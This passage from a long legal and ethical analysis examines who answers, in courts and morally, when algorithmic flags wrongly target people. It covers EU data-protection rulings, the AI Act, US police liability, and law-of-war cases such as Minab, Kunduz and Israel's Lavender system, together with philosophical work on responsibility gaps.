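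In *Kadi II* (2013), the EU's Court of Justice ruled on sanctions against Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman. The EU had frozen his assets because a UN committee had listed him as an associate of al-Qaeda, which he denied. The court held that the burden of proving the reasons for a listing falls on the authorities, not the listed person. At least one reason has to be specific, supported by evidence and sufficient to justify the listing. Judges may look at secret evidence, but if the authorities refuse to produce it, the court must decide without it. Some of the allegations against Kadi were specific enough, but the authorities had given the court no evidence for them, so he won.

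These rulings also affect what an agency needs to record when it first acts on a flag. An official can summarise a secret witness statement without naming the witness. But if the only ground for detaining a man is that a random forest gave him a high score, the agency has no allegation to summarise, and a special advocate has no alleged event to ask him about.

### What the EU judgments require of scores

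EU law requires airlines to give the authorities booking data on passengers. Software compares the data with police databases and with criteria that might indicate terrorism or serious crime. In *Ligue des droits humains* (C-817/19, 2022), the Court of Justice allowed this screening to continue but required officials to set the criteria in advance. It also barred them from using machine learning that can change the criteria or their weights without human intervention. The court was concerned that such software could make it impossible to understand why a passenger had been flagged, which would deprive the passenger of an effective way to challenge the result.

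A person must also check each automated match individually. The court had good evidence for requiring this, because in 2018 and 2019 officials found that at least five out of six people picked out by the automated comparison were false matches. If a passenger goes to court, the judge must be able to examine all the grounds and evidence, including the criteria and how the program applied them. The passenger must be able to do the same, except where state security is at risk.

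The judgment doesn't clearly prohibit a trained model that stays fixed once in use. But a fixed random forest can be just as hard to understand as one that keeps learning, so the court's concern about people's ability to challenge decisions effectively should apply to it too. An NSA-style search for couriers would be unlikely to meet that standard.

In *SCHUFA* (C-634/21), decided in December 2023, the court considered when a credit score counts as a decision. A bank had refused a loan to a woman in Germany after the credit agency SCHUFA gave her a poor score. The EU's general data protection law gives people a right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing. SCHUFA argued that it had only calculated a number and that the bank had made the decision. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the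 bank "draws strongly" on it.

This is close to the opposite of DHS's approach to ELITE, which treats the software as less important because an officer acts last. Under the court's approach, an immigration agency could not avoid the rules by having somebody click "accept" on almost every score. A high acceptance rate alone would not prove that staff drew strongly on the scores, but the agency would need to show that they had checked the files. Police work comes under a separate EU directive with similar wording on automated decisions, so the reasoning in *SCHUFA* might extend to police scores, though the judgment does not cover them.

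A further judgment, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, February 2025), concerned a woman whom a mobile phone company had refused a contract costing about €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The court held that she was entitled to know which of her personal data the company had used and how, in a form she could understand. A complicated formula would not meet this requirement, but telling her how different data would have changed the result might. If the company claims a trade secret, it must give the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much she may see.

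That right would have helped Loomis more than a warning label, because he could have learned whether a particular answer mattered. But it is a right to an explanation, not to reasons, so a woman whose score fell because of an unpaid bill might still not know whether the bill was hers. The right also applies after the decision, which is much more tolerable when the decision concerns a phone contract than when it puts someone in a cell for the night.

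### The AI Act

Of these laws, the EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, comes closest to requiring reasons before AI flags a person. Since February 2025, Article 5(1)(d) has banned the use of AI to predict, based solely on profiling or personality traits, the risk that a person will commit a crime. The ban does not cover AI that supports a human assessment of whether someone was involved in a crime, if that assessment already rests on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to criminal activity.

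The wording leaves large gaps. Chicago's first model predicted who would be shot, so it might fall outside a ban on predicting who will offend, even though police seem to have used its list to look for suspects. A police force could also argue that its system doesn't rely "solely" on profiling because an analyst reviews the results. That argument should fail if the analyst adds no facts, but courts haven't yet decided how much an analyst must contribute.

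The Act classifies many other police, migration and border systems as high-risk, which it regulates but does not ban. Under Article 14, suppliers must design these systems so that overseers can understand their limits, interpret their output, remain aware of automation bias and overrule the systems. Article 26 requires the agencies that use them to appoint overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. It also bars police from making a decision that has an adverse legal effect on someone based solely on a face match from recorded footage. Article 86 gives people affected by certain high-risk systems a right to an explanation of the system's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements, although other laws can restrict this right.

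None of these duties guarantees that the approver will see a dated record about the person flagged. An agency could train its staff thoroughly, warn them about automation bias and still show them only a score. Article 86 comes closest, because a decision's "main elements" should include the facts behind it. But the explanation goes to the affected person, after the decision.

Most of the duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. A week before that date, an amending law called the Digital Omnibus came into force and postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems used in areas such as policing and migration, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The amending law did not postpone the ban in Article 5(1)(d). It is less clear whether it postponed Article 86, which is in a different chapter of the Act but depends on which systems count as high-risk.

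The Act does not apply to AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The exclusion depends on how the AI is used, so if a company such as Palantir sold similar software to an army and a police force, only the police version would come under the Act. If the police later used the army's version to find suspects, the Act would cover that use too. The Act would therefore give a man wrongly flagged by an EU government some protection if the police wanted to question him, but none if the army wanted to attack him.

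### Who pays for a wrong flag?

In the United States, someone wrongly arrested by local police can sue the officer for violating the Constitution. The main obstacle is qualified immunity, which protects officers unless they broke a rule that was clearly established at the time. This favours officers who use new technology, because the first person it harms may have no earlier case to cite. Judge Meredith refused to give the Florence detective immunity at this stage, because arresting someone without probable cause was already plainly unlawful and using software to choose the suspect did not change that.

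An officer who has received a policy against treating face matches as proof can hardly claim to have thought that a match was proof. Florence's own policy treated face matches only as leads, according to Osorio's complaint, and a model policy from the Kentucky League of Cities (2025) states that face recognition does not by itself establish probable cause. However, breaking an internal policy does not automatically violate the Constitution.

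A city does not have immunity, but it isn't automatically liable for what its police officers do. The person arrested must show that a policy, a custom or a serious failure of training caused the violation. *Reno PD liability in facial recognition arrest lawsuit comes down to training* (Burt, 2026) describes a Nevada case that depends on this question. It makes sense to look for fault in training, since an officer who was never taught that a match can be wrong has a better excuse than the department that supplied the software. But if an officer has immunity and the city's training was adequate, an innocent person may receive nothing.

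The law professor Joanna Schwartz found in *Police Indemnification* (2014) that governments paid about 99.98 percent of the money people recovered in civil rights cases against police in the places she studied. A large award may therefore do more to change a city's rules than to make an individual officer more careful.

Federal agents are even harder to sue personally. In *Egbert v. Boule* (2022), the Supreme Court refused to allow a constitutional claim for damages against a Border Patrol agent and made new claims of that kind very difficult. People wrongly arrested by ICE can sometimes sue the US government instead, but it may avoid liability for decisions that involve official discretion. In *Martin v. United States* (2025), a family sued after FBI agents raided their Atlanta house by mistake, and the Supreme Court sent the case back to a lower court to reconsider how far that exception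 goes. A judge might treat the choice to buy a flagging system as discretionary even if an agent's failure to check an address was not.

Suppliers rarely seem to pay compensation. Clearview warns that its results are not admissible in court, which helps the company argue that police were wrong to rely on them. That defence is reasonable if the supplier was honest about the error rate and police ignored it, but much less convincing if the supplier advertised its product as a way to identify criminals or knew that customers routinely made arrests on its results. Claims against private users of the technology may be more promising. Harvey Murphy, whose case opens Fan's article, sued the retailers he blamed for a false match that led to his arrest for armed robbery. In the EU, new product liability rules treat software as a product from 9 December 2026, but they cover injury, damaged property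 and lost data, not wrongful detention as such.

A settlement can change police practice as well as provide damages. Detroit agreed in 2024 to pay Robert Williams $300,000, and its police accepted limits on arrests that follow a face match. The city also agreed to train officers in the risks of face recognition and to review cases since 2017 in which police had used it to obtain an arrest warrant. A federal court can enforce the agreement for four years. The review may be the most valuable part, because an innocent person who pleaded guilty, or never learned about the match, would have had no reason to sue.

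## What does the law of war require, and whom can it punish?

The law of armed conflict lets armies kill enemy fighters without warning, trial or proof of a crime. A person wrongly arrested by police can deny the accusation, call a lawyer and perhaps sue, but someone wrongly put on an army's target list may learn of the mistake only when the attack comes. The law protects people who are not enemy fighters mainly by placing duties on those who plan and approve attacks. The fullest written version of those duties is in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that more than 170 states have joined.

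### What an approver must do

An approver may order attacks on people only if they are fighters or civilians directly taking part in hostilities, and civilians regain their protection when they stop. Lawyers disagree about who counts as a fighter in an armed group. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) limited the category in its 2009 guidance to members whose continuing role is to fight, while the United States takes a broader view of membership. On either view, a civil defence worker doesn't become a fighter because Hamas runs the government that pays him. A flag that means only "affiliated with Hamas" therefore doesn't establish that someone is a lawful target, even when it is accurate.

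Article 57 of the Protocol requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is not civilian. Britain and several other states take "feasible" to mean practically possible in all the circumstances at the time, including military ones. An officer deciding whether to bomb a junior militant's house can usually take a day to make checks, such as requesting phone records, that a platoon under fire from a rooftop has no time for. Elliott, in *Expedient or Reckless?*, doubts that most targets of Israel's first strikes on Gaza were urgent, because Israel had no troops there on 8 October 2023.

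Article 50 requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian when in doubt, and Article 52 has a similar presumption for buildings such as houses and schools. The Protocol doesn't define how much doubt is enough. When Britain ratified it, it declared that the rule on persons applies only to "substantial doubt" that remains after a commander has assessed the available information.

This rule does little to protect civilians when an attacker is confident but wrong. The targeting staff who saw the school in Minab listed as a naval facility may have had no doubt about it. An approver who sees a name and a high rating may have none either, because nothing on the screen suggests that the man might be a civilian. The duty to verify is more useful here because it applies even when the approver has no doubt.

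Attackers must also cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is civilian. A separate rule forbids attacks expected to cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage. A wrong flag distorts that comparison too, because killing a man who isn't a fighter brings no military advantage to weigh against the deaths of his family.

### Countries outside the Protocol

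The United States and Iran signed the Protocol but never ratified it, and Israel never signed. All three still have to follow customary law, the rules that states generally observe because they consider them legally binding. Human Rights Watch (2026) treated the duties to verify targets and cancel mistaken attacks as customary law that applied in the Iran war. The American and Israeli governments accept that they must distinguish fighters from civilians and take feasible precautions. The presumption of civilian status has been more controversial.

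Israel's Supreme Court set a demanding standard in its 2006 judgment on targeted killings. Aharon Barak, its recently retired president, wrote that the army needs thoroughly verified information about a person's identity and activities, and that it bears a heavy burden of proof. When in doubt, it must verify carefully before attacking, and after an attack there must be an independent investigation into whether it identified the right person. If officers did approve Lavender's names after checking only that the target was male, they fell far short of this standard. The Israeli military describes directives under which an analyst examines each target independently, and these are much closer to it.

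In the 2015 edition of its Law of War Manual, the Pentagon denied that customary law contains any presumption of civilian status. In July 2023 it revised the manual to require anyone planning, authorising or carrying out an attack to presume in good faith that people and objects are protected, unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives. It also described a duty to take feasible precautions to verify that targets are military objectives.

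The American wording still differs from the Protocol's because it depends on what the information indicates. A military lawyer could therefore argue that a high score is itself information indicating that a man is a fighter. That argument would be reasonable only if someone had tested how often such scores were right in similar conditions.

### The reasonable commander

Courts judge an attacker by the information available at the time. An early example is the case of Lothar Rendulic, a German general who devastated northern Norway in 1944 because he wrongly believed that Soviet troops were pursuing his army. An American tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted him on that charge in 1948, finding that he could honestly have judged the destruction necessary from the facts as they appeared to him.

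Later judges put more weight on whether the belief was reasonable. In 2003, the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia convicted Stanislav Galić, a Bosnian Serb general, over the sniping and shelling of civilians in Sarajevo. Prosecutors in such a case had to show that no reasonable person in the attacker's circumstances could have believed that the victim was a combatant, which favours the attacker when the facts are unclear.

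A commander can't rely on ignorance that he could easily have avoided. In 2000, a committee advising the same tribunal's prosecutor on NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia wrote that commanders must set up an effective system for gathering and evaluating intelligence on targets. It said they must also direct their forces to use the available technical means to identify targets properly. Under this standard, the unconnected intelligence systems behind the attack on the school in Minab could count against the command, even if they help to excuse individual officers.

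### Is an unexplained flag enough?

Michael Schmitt, an American scholar of the law of war, considers both of Israel's best-known systems in *The Gospel, Lavender, and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2024). His side of the dispute treats a flag as one more source of intelligence. On this view, the legal test is whether the attacker reasonably believed that the target was lawful, however he came to believe it. Article 57 doesn't mention algorithms or explanations. Commanders often act on reports from allied agencies that won't reveal their sources, and it seems odd to let them rely on a secret informant with a good record but not on a machine with a better one.

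The lawyers Jessica Dorsey and Marta Bo (2025), who have studied decision-support systems in targeting, disagree. They argue that approvers can't meaningfully verify a recommendation if they can't examine its basis. The ICRC likewise wants decision-makers to be able to understand and question the software's output. The comparison with a secret informant is also weak in one respect, because somebody at the allied agency has met the informant and can assess the story, whereas nobody may have examined the facts behind a bare score.

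Separating reasonable belief from verification resolves much of the disagreement. An approver might reasonably believe a flag from a system that careful tests show to be right 90 percent of the time. But if a subscriber record, available in five minutes, would show that the man got his phone after the suspicious calls, an approver who doesn't check it has failed to do everything feasible, however accurate the system is. Schmitt's side is right that the law doesn't require an explanation of the model, and Dorsey and Bo are right about what verification involves whenever there are facts that somebody could check.

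The case is harder when the flag is all the army has and waiting or watching would bring nothing more. Article 57 alone might not forbid the attack then, but the approver would still need a reasonable belief that the target is lawful, and a general assurance that the system works well would hardly support one. For Lavender, the officers described a check of several hundred names by the unit that wanted to use them. Such a check is better than nothing, but it is weak support for a decision to kill, especially after the army changed the threshold and the definition of a militant.

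The final approver does not have to do all the checking personally. The Israeli academics Tal Mimran and Gal Dahan, whom Elliott cites, describe the software's output as a very preliminary stage, after which senior intelligence officers and legal advisers examine the targets and sometimes reject them. Elliott doubts that this review worked at the start of the war. The Israeli air force announced that it had hit 3,600 targets in the first 100 hours, or about 36 an hour. He estimates that ten lawyers were on duty for targeting at a time, a number he considers generous. If they reviewed every target, each had about 17 minutes per file. That could be enough time to read a good summary of the evidence, but far too little to notice that the evidence was missing and find it.

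A former US military lawyer named Cox commented on Elliott's article, objecting that the law doesn't require a lawyer to review every target. He is correct, because the duty falls on those who plan and decide on attacks. But Cox also wrote that he had reviewed thousands of target files, and that his concerns had several times prevented attacks that would have harmed civilians. His experience is good evidence for having a second person read the file, even where the law lets the army decide whether to do so.

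The law professor Ashley Deeks anticipated this dispute in *Predicting Enemies* (2018). She expected armed forces to adopt predictive algorithms like those used by police and judges, and argued that they should learn from the problems those algorithms had caused with transparency, reliability and lawful use. She warned of a "double black box", in which people working out of public view use software that can't be explained. She proposed that the military state openly how, when and on what legal basis it uses such predictions. That would help outsiders judge the policy, but the military would still have to check for mistaken flags itself.

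### When does a mistake become a war crime?

An attack can violate the law of war without being a war crime. *The Iranian School Strike* (Rona, 2026) begins from this distinction. The Rome Statute, the treaty behind the International Criminal Court (ICC), makes it a war crime to intentionally direct an attack against civilians. Unless the treaty provides otherwise, Article 30 requires both intent and knowledge. A person intends a consequence if they mean to cause it or are aware that it will occur in the ordinary course of events. In the case of the Congolese militia leader Thomas Lubanga, the court's appeals judges interpreted "will occur in the ordinary course of events" to mean virtual certainty.

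Under Article 32 of the Rome Statute, a mistake of fact, even an unreasonable one, excludes guilt if it means the accused lacked the required intent or knowledge. An approver who foolishly but sincerely trusted an AI's flag has a defence at the ICC to a charge of intentionally attacking civilians. The rule is uncomfortable because an army can make that defence easier by showing its approvers less information. An approver who avoids opening a file because he suspects what is in it has a weaker defence, since judges may infer that he knew.

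Recklessness lies between negligence and intent. A reckless attacker is aware of a substantial risk that the target is civilian and unreasonably goes ahead. In *Galić*, the judges held that the Protocol's term "wilfully", applied to attacks on civilians, includes recklessness but excludes mere negligence. ICC judges have generally read Article 30 more narrowly, so a reckless attack could be a crime under customary law, as the Yugoslavia tribunal understood it, and go unpunished at the ICC.

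For an attack on one man who turns out to be a civilian, the law works roughly as follows.

| The approver's conduct | Breach of the rules on attack? | War crime? |
|---|---|---|
| Made every feasible check and reasonably believed that he was a fighter | No | No |
| Skipped an easy check but sincerely believed that he was a fighter | Yes | Generally no, though military offences may apply |
| Knew of a substantial risk that he was a civilian and attacked anyway | Yes | Yes under *Galić*, probably not at the ICC |
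| Knew that he was a civilian taking no part in hostilities | Yes | Yes |

The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* (2026), an interview with Bo, describes how gross failures to verify a target can help a prosecutor prove intent, knowledge or recklessness, even though a failure to take precautions isn't a war crime in itself. A commander who ignored three warnings will struggle to convince a court that he saw no risk. If the warnings never reached him, the evidence that he saw the risk is much weaker.

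Existing cases don't settle whether a commander can be convicted for approving a list of targets when he is virtually certain that it includes civilians but doesn't know which names are wrong. If each name has a 90 percent chance of being right, someone approving a single name can sincerely believe that the man is a fighter. But if a commander approves attacks on 100 such names and the errors are independent, the chance that all 100 are right is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.003 percent, so he is virtually certain that at least one target is a civilian. A prosecutor could argue that this satisfies even the ICC's strict test.

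The commander would reply that he directed every attack at a suspected fighter and none at civilians as such, and that any large campaign includes some mistakes. That is a serious defence if errors remained after he had made every feasible check, but a poor one if he knew the error rate and abolished the checks that would have reduced it.

### Who could answer for one wrong attack?

Suppose a system flags a shopkeeper as a target because he uses his brother's old phone, and an air strike kills him at home. The crew who dropped the bomb knew only the coordinates. Unless they saw something that revealed the mistake, it would be hard to convict them of anything. An analyst who noticed the date the phone changed hands and forwarded the name anyway would be much more exposed to prosecution, because he knew the shopkeeper might be the wrong target.

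When one agency supplies a wrong target and another attacks it, nobody may be criminally punished. In 1999, during NATO's campaign against Yugoslavia, an American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people, because US intelligence officials had mistaken it for a Yugoslav arms agency. The committee advising the Yugoslavia tribunal's prosecutor concluded that the aircrew bore no responsibility for being given the wrong target. It also thought it inappropriate to hold senior leaders criminally responsible, since another agency had given them wrong information. The CIA dismissed one officer and reprimanded six others, and the United States paid compensation, but nobody faced a criminal trial.

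The commander who approved the shopkeeper's name could be directly guilty if he ordered the attack knowing that the man was a civilian. Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, which covers command responsibility, a military commander is also liable for crimes by forces under his effective control if he knew or should have known about them and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. "Should have known" is a much lower standard than Article 30's. But Article 28 applies only if a subordinate has committed a crime, and an analyst who made an honest mistake hasn't. A commander who carelessly runs a system that produces many honest mistakes may therefore not be liable under Article 28.

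Senior civilian officials are even harder to convict, because Article 28 requires prosecutors to show that a civilian superior knew of the crimes or consciously disregarded information that clearly indicated them. Cutting the staff who keep lists of schools makes mistakes more likely, but it isn't in itself a war crime. Lawfare argued that the inquiry into Minab should still consider whether Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's cuts to such work contributed to the attack. The University of Western Australia's *Six months into the US‑Iran war, will there be any accountability* recounts that Hegseth has also complained of "stupid rules of engagement" and promised "no quarter". An order to give no quarter, which means killing people who can no longer fight, would itself be a war crime. But in the Minab case, these remarks are evidence only of his attitude and don't establish what he knew about the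 building.

The developer is the least likely defendant. The ICC can try people but not companies, and an engineer is guilty of assisting a crime there only if he acted for the purpose of facilitating it. Selling a system that makes mistakes doesn't meet that test. An engineer who lowered the threshold during a war, knowing that the army attacked everyone above it without checks, would be more exposed to prosecution, though prosecutors would still have to prove his purpose.

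In American civil courts, military suppliers can often rely on *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988). That case protects a supplier whose product followed government-approved specifications, if the supplier warned the government of dangers that only it knew about. A company might lose this protection if it knew its software ignored how old its intelligence was and let an army believe otherwise.

The state is the simplest party to hold responsible because nobody has to prove that a particular officer had a guilty mind. Under Article 3 of the 1907 Hague Convention on land warfare, which binds the United States, a warring state is responsible for all acts of its armed forces and must pay compensation when it breaks the rules. But the state can argue that it broke no rule because its forces took every feasible precaution, so the shopkeeper's family would need to know what was on the approver's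 screen.

### Kunduz

On 3 October 2015 an American gunship attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, run by Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF), and killed 42 people. The crew was looking for a different building, an intelligence compound that Taliban fighters had seized. US Central Command's investigation, published in April 2016, described a series of errors in which most of the information needed to prevent the attack was available to somebody.

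MSF had given the military the hospital's location, and the hospital was on a list of sites that US forces must not strike. The crew took off early without a full briefing, and the aircraft's data link failed, so they didn't have the list. They entered the correct coordinates for the target compound, but the system pointed to an empty field. They then chose the hospital because it was the nearest large building that roughly fitted the verbal description. When the aircraft returned to its earlier position, the system pointed correctly to the target compound, but the crew trusted the description instead.

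About a minute before opening fire, the crew sent the hospital's coordinates to their headquarters. Staff there had access to the list of protected sites but didn't notice that the coordinates matched one of them. During the attack, MSF telephoned American officers to report it. The headquarters staff didn't realize the mistake until the aircraft had stopped firing.

Central Command found that some personnel had broken the law of armed conflict. It disciplined 16 people, with measures including removal from command, reprimands, counselling and retraining. It brought no criminal charges, saying that the term "war crime" typically applies to intentional acts and that nobody had known the building was a hospital. MSF asked for an independent inquiry and didn't get one.

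The decision not to call the attack intentional was reasonable, but the reasoning left out recklessness, which *Galić* had recognised as sufficient thirteen years earlier. Whether the crew was reckless is debatable. They knew that the aircraft's system and the description did not match, which was a reason to stop and ask. They were also under pressure to help troops on the ground, and believed that they had found the right place. A court martial could have weighed these facts against each other.

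### The finding on Minab

In September 2026 the UN's fact-finding mission on Iran concluded that the attack on the Minab school was a war crime. The mission found "reasonable grounds to believe" that the United States launched an indiscriminate attack that killed or injured civilians or damaged civilian objects (paragraph 126 of its report, reproduced in Opinio Juris' *The Iran IIFFM’s Unconvincing War Crimes Analysis*, 2026). "Reasonable grounds" is a standard for inquiries, well below the proof beyond reasonable doubt that a criminal court would need.

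The mission based the finding on recklessness, saying that the US "acted wilfully, that is with the requisite mental element of recklessness" (Anzalone, *UN Report*, 2026). It held that the failure to update the intelligence and confirm that the building was a military target went beyond negligence. It wrote that the US was "aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object" (Reuters account in AsiaOne, *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, 2026). The mission found that the school was clearly identifiable and saw no evidence of military use.

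Reuters also reported that the US relied on intelligence suggesting that a senior Iranian commander was at the site. Earlier reports focused on the database entry that listed the building as a naval facility. Both could be true, in which case staff had two claims to verify, and a good source on the commander's whereabouts would not have shown them what the building had become.

The mission had much stronger evidence about the building than about what the American reviewers knew. UN Geneva's *HRC 63- Human Rights in Iran* (2026) records that the mission's chair, Sara Hossain, told the Human Rights Council that the report as a whole drew on 73 witnesses, satellite images, videos and expert information, but that investigators had no access to Iran. The investigators could see what a careful reviewer should have noticed, but the United States didn't answer their requests for information, so they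 had to infer what the actual reviewers knew.

That inference is the weakest part of the finding. One analyst had reportedly identified the school years earlier but may have known nothing of the planned attack. The people who developed the target reportedly didn't know about the school. On these reports, the government had the information, but a criminal court would need one person who was aware of the risk and went ahead. A senior officer who knew that the database was unreliable, that the lists of protected sites were out of date and that nobody had vetted the target could plausibly be that person. The unpublished Pentagon review might show whether any such person exists.

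The label "indiscriminate" is also open to question. It normally describes an attack, such as shelling a whole town, that isn't directed at a specific military objective. The missiles that hit the school seem to have gone exactly where US forces aimed them, so one could argue that this was a precise attack on the wrong building and that the proper charge is attacking a civilian object. One could reply that an attack isn't directed at a military objective if the attacker hasn't bothered to establish what the building is. The choice of label would matter to a prosecutor because the Rome Statute has no separate crime of launching an indiscriminate attack.

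Lawyers who think the US committed war crimes in Iran have also criticised the report. The Opinio Juris article calls the analysis unconvincing, although its writer has no doubt that all three warring states committed war crimes. *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission's Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran* (Rona, 2026) argues that the mission could have said more to make a convincing case. Bo had gone further than the mission in March, saying it would be hard to deny that the people responsible either intended an unlawful attack or consciously accepted the risk of one. That seems too strong if those people believed the database.

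Bo also argued that if Maven had used outdated data, the failure to configure it properly would itself breach the duty to take precautions, because such platforms can flag old data and prompt further checks. The feature that Palantir added after the attack complicates this argument. If Maven could not flag old data in February, there was no such function to configure, and the military would instead have to defend its decision to rely on a system without it.

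Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, called the attack deliberate, arguing that countries with such advanced technology could not have hit a school by accident, according to RTHK (2026). This argument fails because an accurate missile can still be aimed at the wrong building. President Trump said in June that nobody had attacked the school on purpose, but the mission's finding doesn't depend on purpose.

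### Which courts could hear a case?

The ICC can try crimes committed on the territory of its members or by their nationals. Palestine joined in 2015, so the court claims jurisdiction over attacks in Gaza. Israel disputes that claim. In November 2024 the court's judges issued arrest warrants for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, and former defence minister, Yoav Gallant. The charges centre on starvation, but the judges also found reasonable grounds to hold both men responsible as civilian superiors for two attacks on civilians. The court's public summary doesn't mention Lavender or any other software.

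Neither Iran nor the United States belongs to the ICC, so the court has no automatic jurisdiction over Minab. The UN Security Council could refer the case, but the United States could veto the referral. Iran could accept the court's jurisdiction by a declaration covering past events, but that would expose its own officials to prosecution for the killings of protesters, which the same UN mission called crimes against humanity.

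American military courts have the clearest jurisdiction over American personnel. In *When Intelligence Fails*, a March analysis of the strike, Orenstein (2026) suggests that Article 92 of the US military code is a more realistic basis for charges than the Rome Statute (quoted in Lawyers, Guns & Money, 2026). Article 92 covers neglect of duty, so prosecutors wouldn't have to prove that anyone meant to hit a school, only that someone had a duty and culpably failed to perform it. A neglect charge fits what is publicly known about Minab better than a war crimes charge does, and it would let a court examine the approver's failure to ask when anyone had last confirmed what the building was.

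Such a case depends on whether the military is willing to bring it. Just Security notes that administrative investigations are separate from criminal ones, and that administrative investigators who find signs of a war crime should refer the matter to criminal investigators immediately. Its research found that signals from commanders can shape what an investigation covers. Other countries can prosecute some war crimes wherever they happen, but they would need a suspect in custody and access to classified American records. Serving heads of government and certain other senior officials also have immunity from foreign courts.

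Iran could seek compensation from the United States, but it may have no court to hear the claim. The International Court of Justice hears disputes only between states that have consented to its jurisdiction. After the US warship Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988, Iran sued there, relying partly on its 1955 friendship treaty with the United States. The two governments settled in 1996, and the US agreed to pay $61.8 million to the victims' families without admitting liability. The US withdrew from the treaty in 2018. The UN mission has called for full compensation for victims, according to Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026), but the mission cannot order it.

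## Is a person to blame for acting on a verdict they could not examine?

A person can deserve blame for harm that no court could punish. Philosophers usually hold that people deserve blame only if they had enough control over the act and knew enough about it. An approver who is free to reject a flag normally has enough control, but may not know enough if the flag comes without reasons.

### What the approver knows

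The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) uses the example of John, who presses a button on a wall and starts a treadmill that Mary is standing on. She falls and breaks her arm. If John thought the button was a light switch, he has an excuse, unless the mistake was his own fault. Some philosophers think he is to blame only if he realised that Mary might break her arm, while others think it is enough that he realised someone might get hurt. The second view is more plausible. A man who drops bricks from a bridge onto a busy road can't excuse himself by saying he didn't know which car he would hit.

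Most approvers know more than John did. They know that their approval may get someone arrested or killed and that some flags are wrong, but not whether this flag is one of them. The philosopher Alexander Guerrero argues that people who are unsure whether an act is permissible can be to blame for going ahead with it. If he is right, the lack of reasons is a weak excuse for an approver who noticed it. Someone who had no cause for doubt, such as an officer whose trainers said that the system had already checked everything, has a much better excuse.

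Ignorance is also a poor excuse if the person is to blame for it. If John worked at the gym and had thrown away the booklet explaining its controls, he would be to blame for not knowing how they worked. An approver who skips the training on a system's errors, or doesn't open an available file, is to blame in much the same way.

Some philosophers, including Michael Zimmerman and Gideon Rosen, would blame John only if he knew that throwing the booklet away was wrong, or if his ignorance resulted from another choice he knew was wrong. On this view, very few people are to blame for what they do in ignorance. A commander who sincerely believed that 20 seconds was long enough to review a target would probably have an excuse. William FitzPatrick thinks ignorance can be blameworthy even without knowing wrongdoing, if it comes from faults such as arrogance, laziness or lack of curiosity and the person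 could reasonably have been expected to do better. Neil Levy objects that an arrogant man who can't see his arrogance has no reason, from his own point of view, to look any further. That objection is less convincing for police and military officers, because their rules require them to check.

### Does a responsibility gap open?

In *The responsibility gap*, Matthias (2004) argued that neither the maker nor the operator of a machine that learns can be morally responsible for what it does, because nobody can predict its behavior. He concluded that society must either stop using such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or accept that nobody is responsible for what they do.

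*Killer Robots* (Sparrow, 2007) applies a similar argument to war. Sparrow imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The programmers may have warned the army that the aircraft could attack the wrong targets, and they couldn't predict the choices of a machine that learns from experience. The commander sent the aircraft out, but if it really chooses its own targets, the commander didn't control that choice. Punishing the aircraft would be pointless because it can't suffer. Sparrow concludes that using such weapons is wrong, since a just war requires that somebody can fairly be held responsible for each death.

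Sparrow accepts that human approval avoids this problem for now. But he thinks a version of it returns when people rely on an AI's judgments. His example is a fighter pilot whose screen marks other aircraft as friend or foe. A person asked to approve a target that an AI has flagged without giving reasons is in much the same position.

The responsibility gap is smaller for flags than for autonomous weapons, though. Nothing happens to the flagged person until somebody acts, so a human could always have prevented the harm. The harm is also easier to foresee than Matthias's argument suggests. Anyone who knew Lavender's reported error rate could expect thousands of mistakes on its list, even without knowing which names were wrong.

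The main reply to the gap is therefore to trace blame to earlier choices. People decided to rely on the system, set its threshold, and decided how long each review could take. They could see that careless choices would get innocent people hurt without predicting any particular flag. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, similarly argues that the military chain of command can settle who is responsible for an autonomous weapon.

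Tracing works only if one of the earlier choices was blameworthy. If an army tested a system thoroughly, kept independent checks and still killed a civilian, there may be nobody to blame. Sparrow accepts that war involves some accidents of this kind, and objects only to weapons that typically leave nobody responsible.

Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, suggest instead that a sufficiently senior person accept "blank check" responsibility in advance. This would be fairer than picking an officer to blame afterwards, and a general who had to sign for a system would have a strong motive to ask for its test results. But Sparrow says that grieving relatives are entitled to know both who was responsible for a death and what that person's reasons were. Under this arrangement they would know that the general was responsible, but if the only ground for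 the attack was a rating, nobody could tell them why the system gave it.

### Too much blame or too little

Blame can also fall on the wrong person. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that the human nearest to a failed system can absorb the blame and so protect the system's reputation, despite having had only limited control over the system. The title refers to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

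One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room didn't show the water level directly, so operators inferred it from a tank that stayed full, and they shut off the emergency pumps. Within two weeks the Los Angeles Times ran a front-page headline blaming the accident mainly on human error. The operators made it worse, as she acknowledges, but other people had designed the control room, and managers had kept the reactor running despite weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe.

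Her counterexample is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s while indicating to the technician that it had delivered no dose. The manufacturer was blamed, and Elish suggests this was because the technicians had no way of knowing about the fault and because the accidents became public only after months of investigation. An approver who sees only a score may know as little as those technicians did, but is much more likely to be blamed because the approver's signature makes it look as if somebody examined the case.

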